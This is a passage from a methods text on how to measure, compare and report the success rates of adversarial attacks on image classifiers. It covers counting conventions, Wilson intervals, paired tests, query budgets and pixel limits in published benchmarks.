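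Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define the success rate as the share of all images whose predicted label changes. If the attack in the example also changed the label on 90 of the 130 images that the classifier already misclassified, this rate would be (261 + 90) / 1,000 = 35.1%. They preferred a success rate to robust accuracy because classifiers start from different clean accuracies. But their formula still includes misclassified images, so it does not fully remove the effect of clean accuracy. They note that the success rate equals 1 minus robust accuracy for a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.

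A published success rate is sometimes too low to have counted images the network already misclassified. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran one-pixel attacks on 500 random CIFAR-10 test images. Their all-convolutional network, AllConv, had a clean accuracy of 85.71%, so it would have mislabelled about 71 of 500 random images before any attack. When the attack could recolour only background pixels, they reported a success rate of 6.2%, or 31 images, so they cannot have counted existing mistakes as successes.

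### Success within a perturbation limit

In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues run each attack once and record d, the size of the smallest change it found that leaves the image mislabelled. They can then read off the success rate at any perturbation limit ε:

success rate at ε = (number of images with d ≤ ε) / (number of all images)

An image that the classifier already mislabels needs no change, so its d is zero and it counts as a success at every limit. In the example, the success rate would start at 13.0% for ε = 0. This is consistent with how *AttackBench* defines robust accuracy, as 1 minus this success rate, which equals clean accuracy at a limit of zero. But it makes the "success rate" the same thing as the error rate after the attack on all images. Anyone who wants the rate on correct images can subtract the starting value and rescale:

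(0.391 − 0.130) / (1 − 0.130) = 0.300

A later description of the same benchmark contains a misprint that could mislead anyone who turns the formula into code. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, print f(x, θ) ≠ y as the condition for a success, where f is the classifier, θ its weights, x the original image and y the true label. This condition tests the image before the attack. Taken literally, it would give 13.0% in the example however good the attack was, provided that every altered image stayed within the limit. The condition should test the altered image, x_adv:

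success rate at ε = (1 / |D|) × Σ 𝟙[ f(x_adv, θ) ≠ y and ‖x_adv − x‖ₚ ≤ ε ]

Here D is the set of test images, the sum runs over all of them, and 𝟙 is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

The success rates in *AttackBench*'s result tables apply when the attacker may change the image by any amount. A working attack should reach 100% under this condition, and σ-zero does. A lower rate suggests a problem with the attack or its code, but a rate of 100% is not evidence that the attack succeeds within a limit of 8/255 or 24 pixels.

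Some papers fix the success rate and report the perturbation limit needed to reach it. The median perturbation is the limit at which half of the attacks succeed, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report the smallest distortion at which at least 90% do. These limits also depend on which images are counted. In the example, the median over all 1,000 images is the 500th smallest value of d. The 130 zeros come first, so the median is the 370th smallest value among the 870 correctly classified images. At that limit, the attack fools 42.5% of those 870 images rather than 50%.

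### Scoring targeted attacks

On CIFAR-10, an attacker has nine possible targets for each image. Suppose someone runs all nine targeted attacks on a photograph of a ship, and only those aimed at "airplane" and "truck" succeed. The image scores 2/9 if we average over the targets, 1 if one success is enough, and 0 if all nine attacks must succeed.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported results for its targeted attacks on CIFAR in a best case, which uses the easiest wrong label, an average case, and a worst case, which uses the hardest. It also reported the average size of the changes, counting only successful attacks. An attack that fails on difficult images can therefore show a smaller average change than one that succeeds on them, so comparing attacks requires both the success rate and the average change.

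Researchers often use "any of nine" as a substitute for an untargeted attack. Wang and colleagues also ran a true untargeted attack, so their results allow a direct comparison. They used 500 images for each of three networks, AllConv, Network in Network and VGG-16:

| Classifier | Pixels changed | Average over nine targets | Any of nine targets | True untargeted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 2.93% | 12.60% | 12.80% |
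| Network in Network | 1 | 5.91% | 21.00% | 21.00% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 22.78% | 44.60% | 43.40% |
| AllConv | 5 | 16.84% | 55.00% | 51.20% |
| Network in Network | 5 | 38.56% | 76.80% | 75.40% |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 70.80% | 93.20% | 92.00% |

The average over nine targets is always much lower than the other two scores, and no fixed factor converts it to either of them. Multiplying it by nine gives the average number of wrong labels the attacker can reach per image, which is 0.26 for one-pixel attacks on AllConv and 2.05 on VGG-16. The number of images fooled depends on how these successes are distributed across images. For each image it could fool, the attack could reach an average of about 2.1 wrong labels on AllConv and 4.6 on VGG-16.

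The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks also depends on the kind of limit on the change to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly larger L2 changes than forcing any wrong label, and that the difference shrank as images grew from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. In their tests, the attacker could keep enlarging the change until the attack worked. A one-pixel attacker cannot do this, which may be why the average targeted rate on AllConv was less than a quarter of the untargeted rate.

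Using "any of nine" as a stand-in for an untargeted attack gives the attacker nine attempts at each image. Each attempt starts from a new random population and aims at a different class, so together they can use up to nine times as many queries as one untargeted run. The extra attempts made little difference for one-pixel attacks but mattered more when the search was harder. When the attack could change five background pixels, "any of nine" reached 66.8% on VGG-16, compared with 48.2% for the true untargeted run.

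The 48.2% itself suggests that the five-pixel search was incomplete. The untargeted attack with three background pixels reached 51.4%, even though an attacker with five pixels can do everything an attacker with three can. The five-pixel search must have missed some changes that would have worked, and nine attempts gave it more chances to find them.

Counting this way can also miss successes. A search aimed at "airplane" may end with the label "truck". The classifier is then wrong, but Su and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both count the attack as a failure because it missed its target. If the separate search for "truck" also fails, the image counts as robust even though the first search fooled the classifier.

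Su and colleagues published both scores for the original CIFAR-10 test set, where "any of nine" had no advantage. It gave 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% on their three networks, compared with 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% for the true untargeted attack. Each targeted search was weaker because it was shortened, although nine together could still use more than three times as many queries as one full run. The targeted attacks were tested on 300 images and the untargeted ones on 500. With samples of that size, even the largest gap, between 32.00% and 35.20%, could easily be due to chance.

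An untargeted attack can legitimately run several targeted attacks and keep the best result, as long as all the attempts count towards its query budget. The white-box attack APGDₜ works this way, and *AttackBench* counts all of its attempts towards a single query budget.

### How precise is a rate from 100 images?

Each attacked image is either a success or a failure, so an experimenter who attacks a random sample of images can put a confidence interval around the success rate. The simplest formula uses the normal approximation, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of attacked images. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and extreme rates:

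(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. For a measured success rate of 30%, the formula gives:

| Attacked images | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 500 | 150 | 26.1% to 34.2% |
| 870 | 261 | 27.0% to 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 29.1% to 30.9% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many images. If the rate covers only correctly classified images, n is the number of those images, so n is 8,700 for a classifier with 87% clean accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

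*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on safety filters for AI models, prefers Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0% or 100%, where the normal approximation is unreliable. In one of its tests, none of 100 attacks succeeded. The normal approximation would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the attack never works, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. The same problem affects strong attacks on CIFAR-10. If an attack leaves only two of 2,000 images correctly labelled, the normal approximation gives an interval for robust accuracy that extends below zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.03% to 0.36%.

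With 100 images, only large differences in success rate are clear. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) compares attacks on AI models that interpret images, using 100 trials per model. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, one version of the paper's own attack succeeded in 70.0% of trials (interval 60.4% to 78.1%), and an older attack succeeded in 20.0% (interval 13.3% to 28.9%). Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same two attacks succeeded in 85.0% and 84.0% of trials, and the paper advises caution about such one-point margins.

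These intervals account only for chance in which images were drawn. Wang and colleagues' untargeted one-pixel attack succeeded on 43.4% of images against VGG-16, while Su and colleagues had reported 31.4%, each on 500 images from the original test set. The intervals, 39.1% to 47.8% and 27.5% to 35.6%, do not overlap, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain the difference. On AllConv, Wang and colleagues had the lower rate, 12.8% compared with 22.6% for Su and colleagues. Each group trained its own networks and set up differential evolution in its own way, and a confidence interval for one experiment does not measure how much these choices affect the success rate.

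### Repeated runs

Most one-pixel programs search at random, so the same attack fools a slightly different set of images each time. Suppose that the attack in the example fools the classifier on 200 of the 870 images in every run, and on another 122 in half of all runs. A single run then succeeds on about 261 images, or 30.0%. An experimenter who runs the attack five times with different random seeds can report several figures:

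| Reported figure | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five runs | 261 | 30.0% |
| Best of the five runs | 267 | 30.7% |
| Images fooled in at least three runs | 261 | 30.0% |
| Images fooled in at least one run | 318 | 36.6% |

Reporting the best complete run inflates the success rate only a little. Counting an image as a success if any run fooled it adds more than six percentage points, because each image gets five chances. With a full differential evolution search, five runs can take 202,000 queries per image instead of 40,400. If the paper gives only the budget for one run, readers will underestimate how many queries the attack used to reach that rate.

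The extra runs can be hard to spot because some attacks restart themselves several times within a single call, and others try several settings and keep the best. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues list both practices among the reasons comparisons favour attacks that use more computing power. An experimenter who tunes a new attack on the test images but runs its competitors with default settings also gives the new attack extra runs.

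Repeated runs show how much a rate varies by chance. In the example, the number of successes would vary with a standard deviation of about 5.5 images, or 0.6 percentage points. But reporting "30.0% ± 0.6" would understate the uncertainty, since all five runs used the same 870 images. The Wilson interval for those images extends about three percentage points in each direction.

Treating five runs on 870 images as 4,350 independent trials would also be wrong. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks deepfake detectors, avoids this mistake. It runs every method with three seeds and takes the majority result for each image. For one test set, it then calculates the Wilson interval from the 713 images, not the 2,139 runs, and reports the variation between seeds separately. Pooling the runs would have made the interval about 1.7 times narrower without adding any images. Likewise, nine targeted attacks on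 one image are not nine independent samples.

"Five seeds" can also mean different things. In *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, changing the seed selects a different subset of the data for one metric and gives the attacks a new starting point for others. A paper should therefore specify whether its error bars show variation from the choice of images or from the attacks' starting points.

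### Comparing two attacks on the same images

Call the attack in the example A, and suppose that the experimenter also runs an attack B on the same 870 images:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 221 | 40 | 261 |
| A fails | 18 | 591 | 609 |
| Total | 239 | 631 | 870 |

A has a success rate of 30.0% and B has 27.5%. Their Wilson intervals, 27.0% to 33.1% and 24.6% to 30.5%, overlap. If the two rates came from independent samples of 870 images each, the 2.5-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. That gives z = 1.2, below the 1.96 usually required, so the experiment would not show a clear difference.

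But both attacks were run on the same 870 images, and treating the samples as independent ignores this. A and B either both succeeded or both failed on 812 of the images, so those results don't show which attack is stronger. The comparison depends on the other 58, where A alone succeeded on 40 and B alone on 18.

McNemar's test uses only these 58 images. If the attacks were equally strong, each image would be equally likely to favour A or B, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 18 would occur with a probability of about 0.005. The common approximation with a continuity correction gives 0.006. Both values are fairly strong evidence that A succeeds more often. A 95% interval for the difference is 0.8 to 4.2 points if it accounts for the pairing and −1.7 to 6.8 points if it does not.

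*SIR* (2026), which compares attacks on AI agents that operate a computer, uses the exact version of this test for the same reason, noting that separate Wilson intervals do not test the difference between methods that faced the same cases. Each case counts once, as a success if at least one attempt within the stated budget worked. With only 50 cases per agent, two methods may disagree on very few. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same method (p = 0.031).

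McNemar's test requires the outcome for each image, so it can't be run on two published success rates alone. The rates would still be 30.0% and 27.5% if A alone had succeeded on 122 images and B alone on 100, but p would then be about 0.16. Few papers publish outcomes for each image. *AttackBench* stores each result under a code calculated from the image itself, so others can match results image by image and make such comparisons. Where *ARMOR++* lacks outcomes for individual images, it reports only whether the intervals overlap and does not claim to have tested the difference.

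A paper that compares many attacks will find some differences by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so *Auto-ART*, with 21 tests, requires p to be below 0.0024. The Holm correction, which *SIR* and *ARMOR++* use, is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If the comparison of A and B had the smallest p-value in a set of nine comparisons, the number in *SIR*, its corrected p-value would be 0.048, just below 0.05. In a set of twelve, the number in *ARMOR++*, it would be 0.064.

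### Combining the attacks

To measure how weak the classifier is, rather than compare the attacks, the experimenter should count every image on which at least one attack succeeded. In the example, there are 221 + 40 + 18 = 279 such images, or 32.1% of the 870. Robust accuracy falls from 60.9% with A alone to 59.1% with both attacks.

The union is a better estimate because an image is vulnerable if either attack fools the classifier on it. An attack can fail even when a working change exists, so Djilani and colleagues describe the robust accuracy measured with an attack as an upper bound on the true value. Adding another attack under the same threat model can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

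Cinà and colleagues apply the same principle across perturbation limits. For each image, they take the smallest successful change that any attack in *AttackBench* found, and they measure each attack against these values. In the invented example, B has the lower success rate but still succeeds on 18 images where A fails. The union uses the queries of both attacks, so its 32.1% describes the classifier and should not be ranked with the single attacks' 30.0% and 27.5%.

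## Matching the perturbation limit and the query budget

Almost any attack succeeds more often when it can change more pixels or make more queries, so a comparison of two search methods has to give both the same pixel limit and query budget. Attack A's lead over attack B in the invented example would mean little if A could recolour three pixels and B only one, or if A had 40,000 queries per image and B only 1,000.

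### Success against pixels and against queries

Suppose an experimenter records, for every image, the number of queries q after which the attack first fools the classifier without changing more than k pixels. If the attack never manages this, q is infinite. The success rate then depends on the pixel limit k and the query budget Q:

s(k, Q) = (number of images with q ≤ Q) / (number of attacked images)

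Fixing k and varying Q gives a curve of success against queries. Fixing Q and varying k gives a curve of success against pixels.

*GreedyPixel* plots one attack's success rate against both the query budget and the share of pixels it could change, using 1,000 images and one standard CIFAR-10 classifier. The attack could shift each colour value by at most four steps out of 255. When it could change every pixel, it succeeded on 92.6% of the images within 5,000 queries, 99.6% within 10,000 and 100% within 15,000. It succeeded on 29.9% of the images when limited to a tenth of the pixels, 86.1% with three tenths and 97.6% with half.

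The two limits interact. GreedyPixel makes eight queries for each pixel it visits, so it can visit 625 pixels with 5,000 queries. But its success rate was higher with 512 pixels and up to 20,000 queries (97.6%) than with 625 pixels and 5,000 queries (92.6%), probably because the larger budget let it revise the same pixels more than once.

One long run usually gives the success rate at every smaller query budget, but not for an attack whose search depends on its total budget. Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels as its budget runs out, and Croce and colleagues scale this schedule to the total budget. The first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run therefore explore more than a run with a budget of 1,000 would, and may succeed less often.

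The ranking of two attacks can also change with the query budget. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) tested five label-only attacks on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with an L2 limit of 1.0. Below 5,000 queries, the paper's own attack, AutoDA, had a higher success rate than Sign-OPT, an attack from 2020. At 20,000 queries, Sign-OPT was ahead on one adversarially trained classifier, 60.3% to 57.4%. On the standard classifier, all three older attacks had reached 100% by then, so they cannot be ranked by success rate at that budget.

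### Fixed-limit and minimum-change attacks

A fixed-limit attack tries to fool the classifier on as many images as possible within a given limit. Sparse-RS works this way, always recolouring exactly k pixels and stopping at its first success. A minimum-change attack looks for the smallest successful change to each image. CornerSearch does this by starting with one pixel and adding more. AutoDA starts with an image so noisy that the classifier mislabels it, then moves back towards the original while the label stays wrong.

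A fixed-limit attack produces a success rate at one limit. A minimum-change attack produces a distance for every image, and an experimenter can convert these distances into a success rate at the same limit. Cinà and colleagues do this in *AttackBench*, and Fu and colleagues did it for AutoDA.

The query budgets still need care. A minimum-change attack can supply the whole pixel curve from one run, but a fixed-limit attack needs a new run for each limit. If every run gets 10,000 queries, a fixed-limit attack tested at five limits uses up to 50,000 queries per image, while a minimum-change attack must produce all five points from 10,000. A minimum-change attack also often keeps making queries after its first success, so counting all of them can overstate how many it needed to meet a generous pixel limit. An experimenter can avoid this by recording the fewest pixels that have worked so far after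 each query, which gives s(k, Q) for every combination of limits.

### The Pixle table

*Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) introduced an attack that uses only colours already in the image. The main version copies a random square patch of nine pixels over nine other positions. It tries 50 such changes per round, keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the true class, and starts the next round from there. It stops when the classifier gives a wrong label or after 100 rounds.

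They compared Pixle with OnePixel, an implementation of the differential evolution attack, and with ScratchThat, which uses differential evolution to draw coloured lines across the image. The attacks were untargeted, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. The results for ResNet18 (elsewhere the paper calls the network ResNet20) were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average pixels changed | Average "iterations" |
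|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 64.7% | 5 | 5,125 |
| ScratchThat | 99.7% | 38.3 | 1,010 |
| Pixle | 100% | 26.8 | 119 |

Copying a few dozen pixels was enough for Pixle to fool this classifier on every image, usually after few queries, but these results do not show that it would beat differential evolution at the same pixel limit. OnePixel could change only five pixels, whereas Pixle could in principle overwrite 900 of the image's 1,024 (100 rounds of nine). Extra pixels alone can close a gap of this size. In Wang and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from one pixel to five quadrupled the success rate of differential evolution on AllConv.

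A second experiment brings the limits closer together. With single-pixel patches, Pixle still succeeded on every image, changing 6.9 pixels and making 314 queries on average. This suggests that it would do well at a limit of five pixels, but its success rate at that limit cannot be calculated from the average. Pixle could have averaged 6.9 by changing three pixels on 70% of the images and 16 on the rest, which would give a success rate of 70% at five pixels, or by changing six on 90% of them and 15 on the rest, which would give a rate of zero.

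Stopping Pixle after five single-pixel rounds would limit it to five changed pixels and at most 250 queries per image. If Pixle then had the higher success rate, that would be good evidence that its search is more effective, because OnePixel can use any colour and so could make every change that Pixle can.

### What an iteration costs

Ponponi and colleagues define an iteration as one submission of an image to the classifier, or one query. They also call a generation of differential evolution an iteration, though it takes one query per population member. Their iteration counts are therefore worth checking against each attack's settings.

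Pixle's figures are consistent with one query per iteration. With 50 queries per round, an attack that takes 119 queries ends in its third round, after copying three patches of nine pixels, or 27 pixels. The figure in the table is 26.8. With single-pixel patches, an attack that takes 314 queries ends in its seventh round, after copying seven pixels, and the average was 6.9.

OnePixel used a population of 100 for 50 generations, so a full search takes 5,100 queries including the initial population. On VGG11, the other CIFAR-10 classifier, the reported average is exactly 5,100, with no variation between images. Yet 84.5% of the attacks succeeded, and the paper states that every attack stops at its first success. The reported average therefore seems to be the size of the full search rather than the number of queries the successful attacks needed. The average on ResNet18 is 5,125, which is above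 the maximum for a full search.

ScratchThat's count is harder to explain. A population of 50 run for 50 generations would take 2,550 queries, but the table gives 1,010 for both classifiers, again without variation.

The 43-fold gap between OnePixel's 5,125 queries and Pixle's 119 is a misleading measure of their relative efficiency, because 119 is an average lowered by stopping early, while 5,125 is probably close to a full budget. Pixle's own full budget was 100 rounds of 50 queries, or 5,000, so the two attacks had nearly the same query budget despite their very different pixel limits. The comparison would have been far less fair with the default OnePixel settings in Torchattacks, the library whose code Ponponi and colleagues adapted for that attack. Those defaults, a population of ten and ten steps, allow only about 110 queries.

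The paper's description of Pixle's query curve also conflicts with its averages. The paper states that Pixle fools VGG11 on 80% of CIFAR-10 images within 600 iterations. If the other 20% each took more than 600, the average over all images would be above 120, but the main table gives 80. The curve may come from single-pixel patches, which took 343 queries on average.

More recent attacks reach similar rates with fewer pixels. *BRUSLEATTACK* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) presented a score-based attack designed to change as few pixels as possible. *GreedyPixel* later tested this attack with ten pixels and up to 20,000 queries, and it succeeded on 98.7% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. That test used a different classifier from the Pixle test, so the two success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

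### Sparse-RS with 24 pixels

Croce and colleagues gave every attack the same pixel limit in their CIFAR-10 comparison. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy. One of the two classifiers was adversarially trained against L2 attacks and the other against L1 attacks (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes).

| Attack | L2-trained, 24 pixels | L1-trained, 24 pixels | L2-trained, 24 colour values | L1-trained, 24 colour values |
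|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ (white-box) | 68.7% | 72.7% | – | – |
| FMN (white-box) | – | – | 52.9% | 28.2% |
| CornerSearch | 59.3% | 64.9% | 43.2% | 29.4% |
| Sparse-RS | 85.7% | 81.0% | 63.4% | 38.3% |

Sparse-RS had 10,000 queries per image, while CornerSearch needed more than 17,000. Sparse-RS won with the smaller budget, so this mismatch does not weaken the result. A mismatch is a problem when it favours the winner, as the pixel limits do in the Pixle table. The comparison did put CornerSearch at a disadvantage in another way, because Croce and colleagues scored it on successes within 24 pixels, although its designers built it to find the smallest change.

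The choice of limit affected the robust error at least as much as the choice of attack. Allowing Sparse-RS to change 24 whole pixels instead of 24 colour values raised the robust error by 22 percentage points on one classifier and 43 on the other. Sparse-RS led CornerSearch by between 9 and 26 points. Comparing one attack's result from the pixel columns with the other's from the colour-value columns would therefore mostly measure the difference between the limits.

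Attacks also need fewer queries when the pixel limit is looser. Croce and colleagues tested Sparse-RS on ImageNet, attacking only correctly classified images. With a limit of 50 pixels, it needed an average of 737 queries on a VGG network and succeeded on 97.6% of the images. With 150 pixels, it needed an average of 171 and succeeded on all of them. An attack can therefore appear more efficient because it is allowed to change more of the image.

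### Averages that leave out the failures

Many papers summarise the query curve as an average. If this average covers only successful attacks, failing on the difficult images can improve it.

In a hypothetical test, 60 of 100 images are easy to attack and 40 are hard, and each attack has a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The weak attack fools the classifier on each easy image after 100 queries and fails on all the hard ones. The strong attack needs 80 queries for each easy image and also succeeds on 30 of the hard images after 4,000 queries each.

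| | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on all 100 images | 60% | 90% |
| Average queries, successes only | 100 | 1,387 |
| Average queries, all images | 4,060 | 2,248 |
| Average queries, images on which both succeed | 100 | 80 |

The strong attack is never slower, but averaging only over successes makes it look almost 14 times slower, because its average includes 30 difficult images that the weak attack's average leaves out. Croce and colleagues therefore average over all images, including the queries used in failed attacks, so attacks with different success rates remain comparable.

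*GreedyPixel* also appears to include failed attacks in its average query count, at the full budget. When the budget rose from 10,000 to 15,000 queries, the attack succeeded on the last 0.4% of the images, each after more than 10,000 queries. These would have raised an average over successes alone by at least 32, but the reported average rose by only 4, from 1,993 to 1,997. This is consistent with an average that had already counted those images at 10,000 queries each.

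Including failed attacks in the average query count can change which attack looks more efficient. In the same paper, an attack called SQBA succeeded on 13.0% of 1,000 images and used 17,418 queries on average. If each of the 870 failures used the full budget of 20,000, they contributed 17,400 to that average, and the successes took only about 138 queries each. If the average covered only successes, SQBA would look about 14 times as efficient as GreedyPixel, which used 1,997 queries on average and succeeded on every image.

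Including the failures makes the average depend on the budget. For a fixed pixel limit, with s(t) for the success rate after t queries and Q for the budget, the average over all images is the area above the query curve:

average queries = (1 − s(0)) + (1 − s(1)) + … + (1 − s(Q − 1))

Each term is the share of images that still need another query, so if the attack never succeeds on some images, every increase in Q adds to the total. Pomponi and colleagues also tested a simpler version of Pixle without separate rounds. Raising its limit from 2,000 to 10,000 iterations increased its success rate on VGG11 only from 93.1% to 94.3%, but more than tripled the average query count, from 206 to 697.

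A larger query budget can reverse a ranking by average queries. When GreedyPixel had no colour limit, it averaged 318 queries, compared with 367 for BruSLeAttack. But BruSLeAttack failed on 13 of the 1,000 images, and at 20,000 queries each, these failures add 260 to its average. With a budget of 10,000, they would add 130, and BruSLeAttack's average would be about 237, lower than GreedyPixel's, provided that all of its successes came within the first 10,000 queries.

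The median number of queries does not change with the budget once more than half of the attacks have succeeded, but it can be low even when many attacks fail. On ImageNet, with a limit of 150 changed pixels, one of Croce and colleagues' baselines had a median of 42 queries, but its mean was 3,447 because it failed on 31.9% of the images. A median or mean is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate and the budget.

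Failures can also hide a real improvement. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* presents OPPSLA as a way to find one-pixel attacks with significantly fewer queries than earlier programs need. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* summarises the result as "3× faster than baselines" and gives the success rate only as "High". We cannot place that speedup on a query curve without knowing the query budget and which images the average includes.

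The two programs described earlier try the same 8,192 extreme-colour changes in different orders. On images where some change works, one needs about 1,640 queries on average and the other might need 100, which would make it about 16 times as fast. If such images are 30% of the total, the averages over all images are 6,226 and 5,764, a difference of only 8%, because both programs try every change on the other 70%. The average over successes is the fair measure here, since both programs succeed on exactly the same images. More generally, an experimenter can compare two attacks' speed on the images where both succeed and report the two success rates separately.

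### Queries before the first attacked image

OPPSLA and AutoDA both make many queries before they attack anything, OPPSLA to choose its program and AutoDA to find the attack algorithm itself. If preparation takes P queries and the finished attack then uses an average of q queries on each of M images, the full cost per image is

q + P / M

Fu and colleagues gave AutoDA a template that starts with a misclassified image and repeatedly proposes one closer to the original. The search builds the part that proposes each new image from ten basic operations, such as adding two vectors. It generated about 125 billion random programs and discarded more than 99.9% of them with quick checks that need no classifier. It tested the rest in batches of 150, running each program for 100 steps on one image, then ran the best program in each batch for another 10,000 steps on each of ten images. Each batch therefore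 takes about 15,000 queries in the first round and 100,000 in the second.

Fu and colleagues ran the search 50 times with up to 500 million queries per run, for a total of up to 25 billion. Divided among the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in their test, that is up to 25 million queries per image, or 1,250 times the largest attack budget they report. They also attacked two other CIFAR-10 classifiers and one ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 images each. Averaged over all 4,000 attacks, the search used up to 6.25 million queries per attack. That maximum would fall to 1,000 per attack only after 25 million attacks.

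These queries went to a small classifier that Fu and colleagues had trained to tell airplanes from automobiles, so the targets received none of them. P is therefore zero if the aim is to avoid detection or stay within a service's query limit. P does count when comparing computation, but computing time is a better unit because a query to a small network takes less computation than one to a large network. Each run took about two hours on one graphics card, so the 50 runs took about 100 hours, or about 90 seconds for each of the 4,000 attacks.

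The query total should include all 50 runs because Fu and colleagues chose the best program from all of them. However, the additional runs improved the result only slightly. The search scored each program by how much of the initial distance to the original image remained at the end. The best program overall left 1.70%, while the best program from a typical run left 1.80%. One run of 500 million queries would have been enough for someone satisfied with a typical result.

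For OPPSLA, P is roughly the number of programs tested, times the number of training images, times the average queries per image. With invented numbers, testing 200 programs on 50 images at 600 queries each takes 6 million queries. If the finished program needs 200 queries per image and an ordinary one needs 600, the saving of 400 per image makes up for the preparation after 15,000 images. Spread over the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, the preparation adds 600 queries per image, for a total of 800, compared with 600 for the ordinary program. Because OPPSLA's programs can transfer to other classifiers, an attacker can also prepare one on a private classifier, without sending the preparation queries to the target.

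Surrogates also need training before they can save queries. On CIFAR-10, GreedyPixel needed 1,997 queries per image when it used a surrogate to rank the pixels and 2,220 when it visited them in random order, a difference of 223. MCG, another attack in the same comparison, needed only 745 queries, but it relies on a separately trained network to generate the changes.

### Pixel attacks with other limits

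Attacks that work one pixel at a time do not necessarily have a small pixel limit. GreedyPixel can visit every pixel in the image, and when it may shift each colour value by at most 4/255, its limit is an L-infinity limit. The following results from *GreedyPixel* all concern the same classifier and 1,000 images, with up to 20,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Pixels open to change | Largest change to one colour value | Success rate |
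|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLeAttack | 10 | 255 steps | 98.7% |
| GreedyPixel, a tenth of the pixels | 102 | 4 steps | 29.9% |
| GreedyPixel | 1,024 | 4 steps | 100% |
| GreedyPixel, no colour limit | 1,024 | 255 steps | 100% |

GreedyPixel could change ten times as many pixels as BruSLeAttack, but under a tight colour limit, and its success rate was less than a third of BruSLeAttack's. When an attack has limits on both the number of pixels it can change and the amount it can change each one, its success rate is comparable only with rates under the same two limits. The lower rate therefore does not show that GreedyPixel is a worse search method.

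Removing the colour limit makes GreedyPixel more similar to BruSLeAttack, and the paper compares the two directly. At eight queries per pixel, GreedyPixel's average of 318 queries covers about 40 pixels, four times BruSLeAttack's limit. The mismatch is larger in the tests on adversarially trained classifiers, where the attacks used all 20,000 queries without stopping early, enough for GreedyPixel to visit every pixel more than twice. On one of these classifiers, GreedyPixel's success rate was 93.2%, compared with 57.1% for BruSLeAttack, but GreedyPixel had no pixel or colour limit.

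The changes also differ in how visible they are to people. *GreedyPixel* includes a study in which 30 participants looked for signs of tampering. On CIFAR-10, they judged the changes invisible in 47 of 50 images from GreedyPixel with the 4/255 limit, but in none of the 50 from BruSLeAttack. Williams (2023) notes in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* that attacks with few pixels often allow colour changes of any size, which makes them easy to detect. The paper's attack tries to minimise both the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. To compare it with an ordinary few-pixel attack, an experimenter would have to limit both and count only the images on which an attack met both limits.

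## Differences between implementations of the same attack

Different implementations of the same attack can have different success rates, even with the same images, classifier, perturbation limit and query budget. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues measured such differences across 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks. Some library versions matched the original code, others found only much larger perturbations, and at least one did not attack the images at all.

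### How *AttackBench* runs an attack

Every implementation ran with its default settings on the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The budget of 2,000 passes per image allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The five target classifiers were chosen to vary. One is an ordinary network with no defence, two are adversarially trained, and one has a defence that makes its gradients hard to use. The fifth has a certified defence, meaning that its developers trained it so that a program can prove, for some images, that small changes to the image won't change the label.

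*AttackBench* puts a wrapper around the classifier and leaves the attack's code unchanged. The wrapper counts passes and records the closest mislabelled image so far. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for every further query, so the attack keeps running without an error but can't find anything new. Recording the closest image matters because some implementations return the image from their last step even when an earlier one was better. Cinà and colleagues credit Pintor and colleagues with demonstrating this fault in 2022.

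Fixed-limit attacks need a limit before they start, so the benchmark runs them at up to ten limits in turn and divides the passes among these runs. For an L1 limit (on the sum of all absolute changes), the first run uses a limit of 10. If the attack fails, the next run doubles the limit, and if it succeeds, the next run halves it. Once one limit has worked and another has failed, the remaining runs narrow the gap between them.

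### The optimality score

An attack's success rate depends on the perturbation limit the experimenter picks, so Cinà and colleagues rank implementations by a score that covers all limits. Let ρ(ε) be the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when the attack may make changes of up to size ε. This curve starts at clean accuracy and falls as ε grows. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area beneath it.

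To see how small the area could be, they build a frontier, which takes for each image the smallest successful change that any implementation found. The frontier reaches zero at ε₀, the size of the change that the hardest image needs. The score is

optimality = (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ(0) × ε₀ − area under the frontier)

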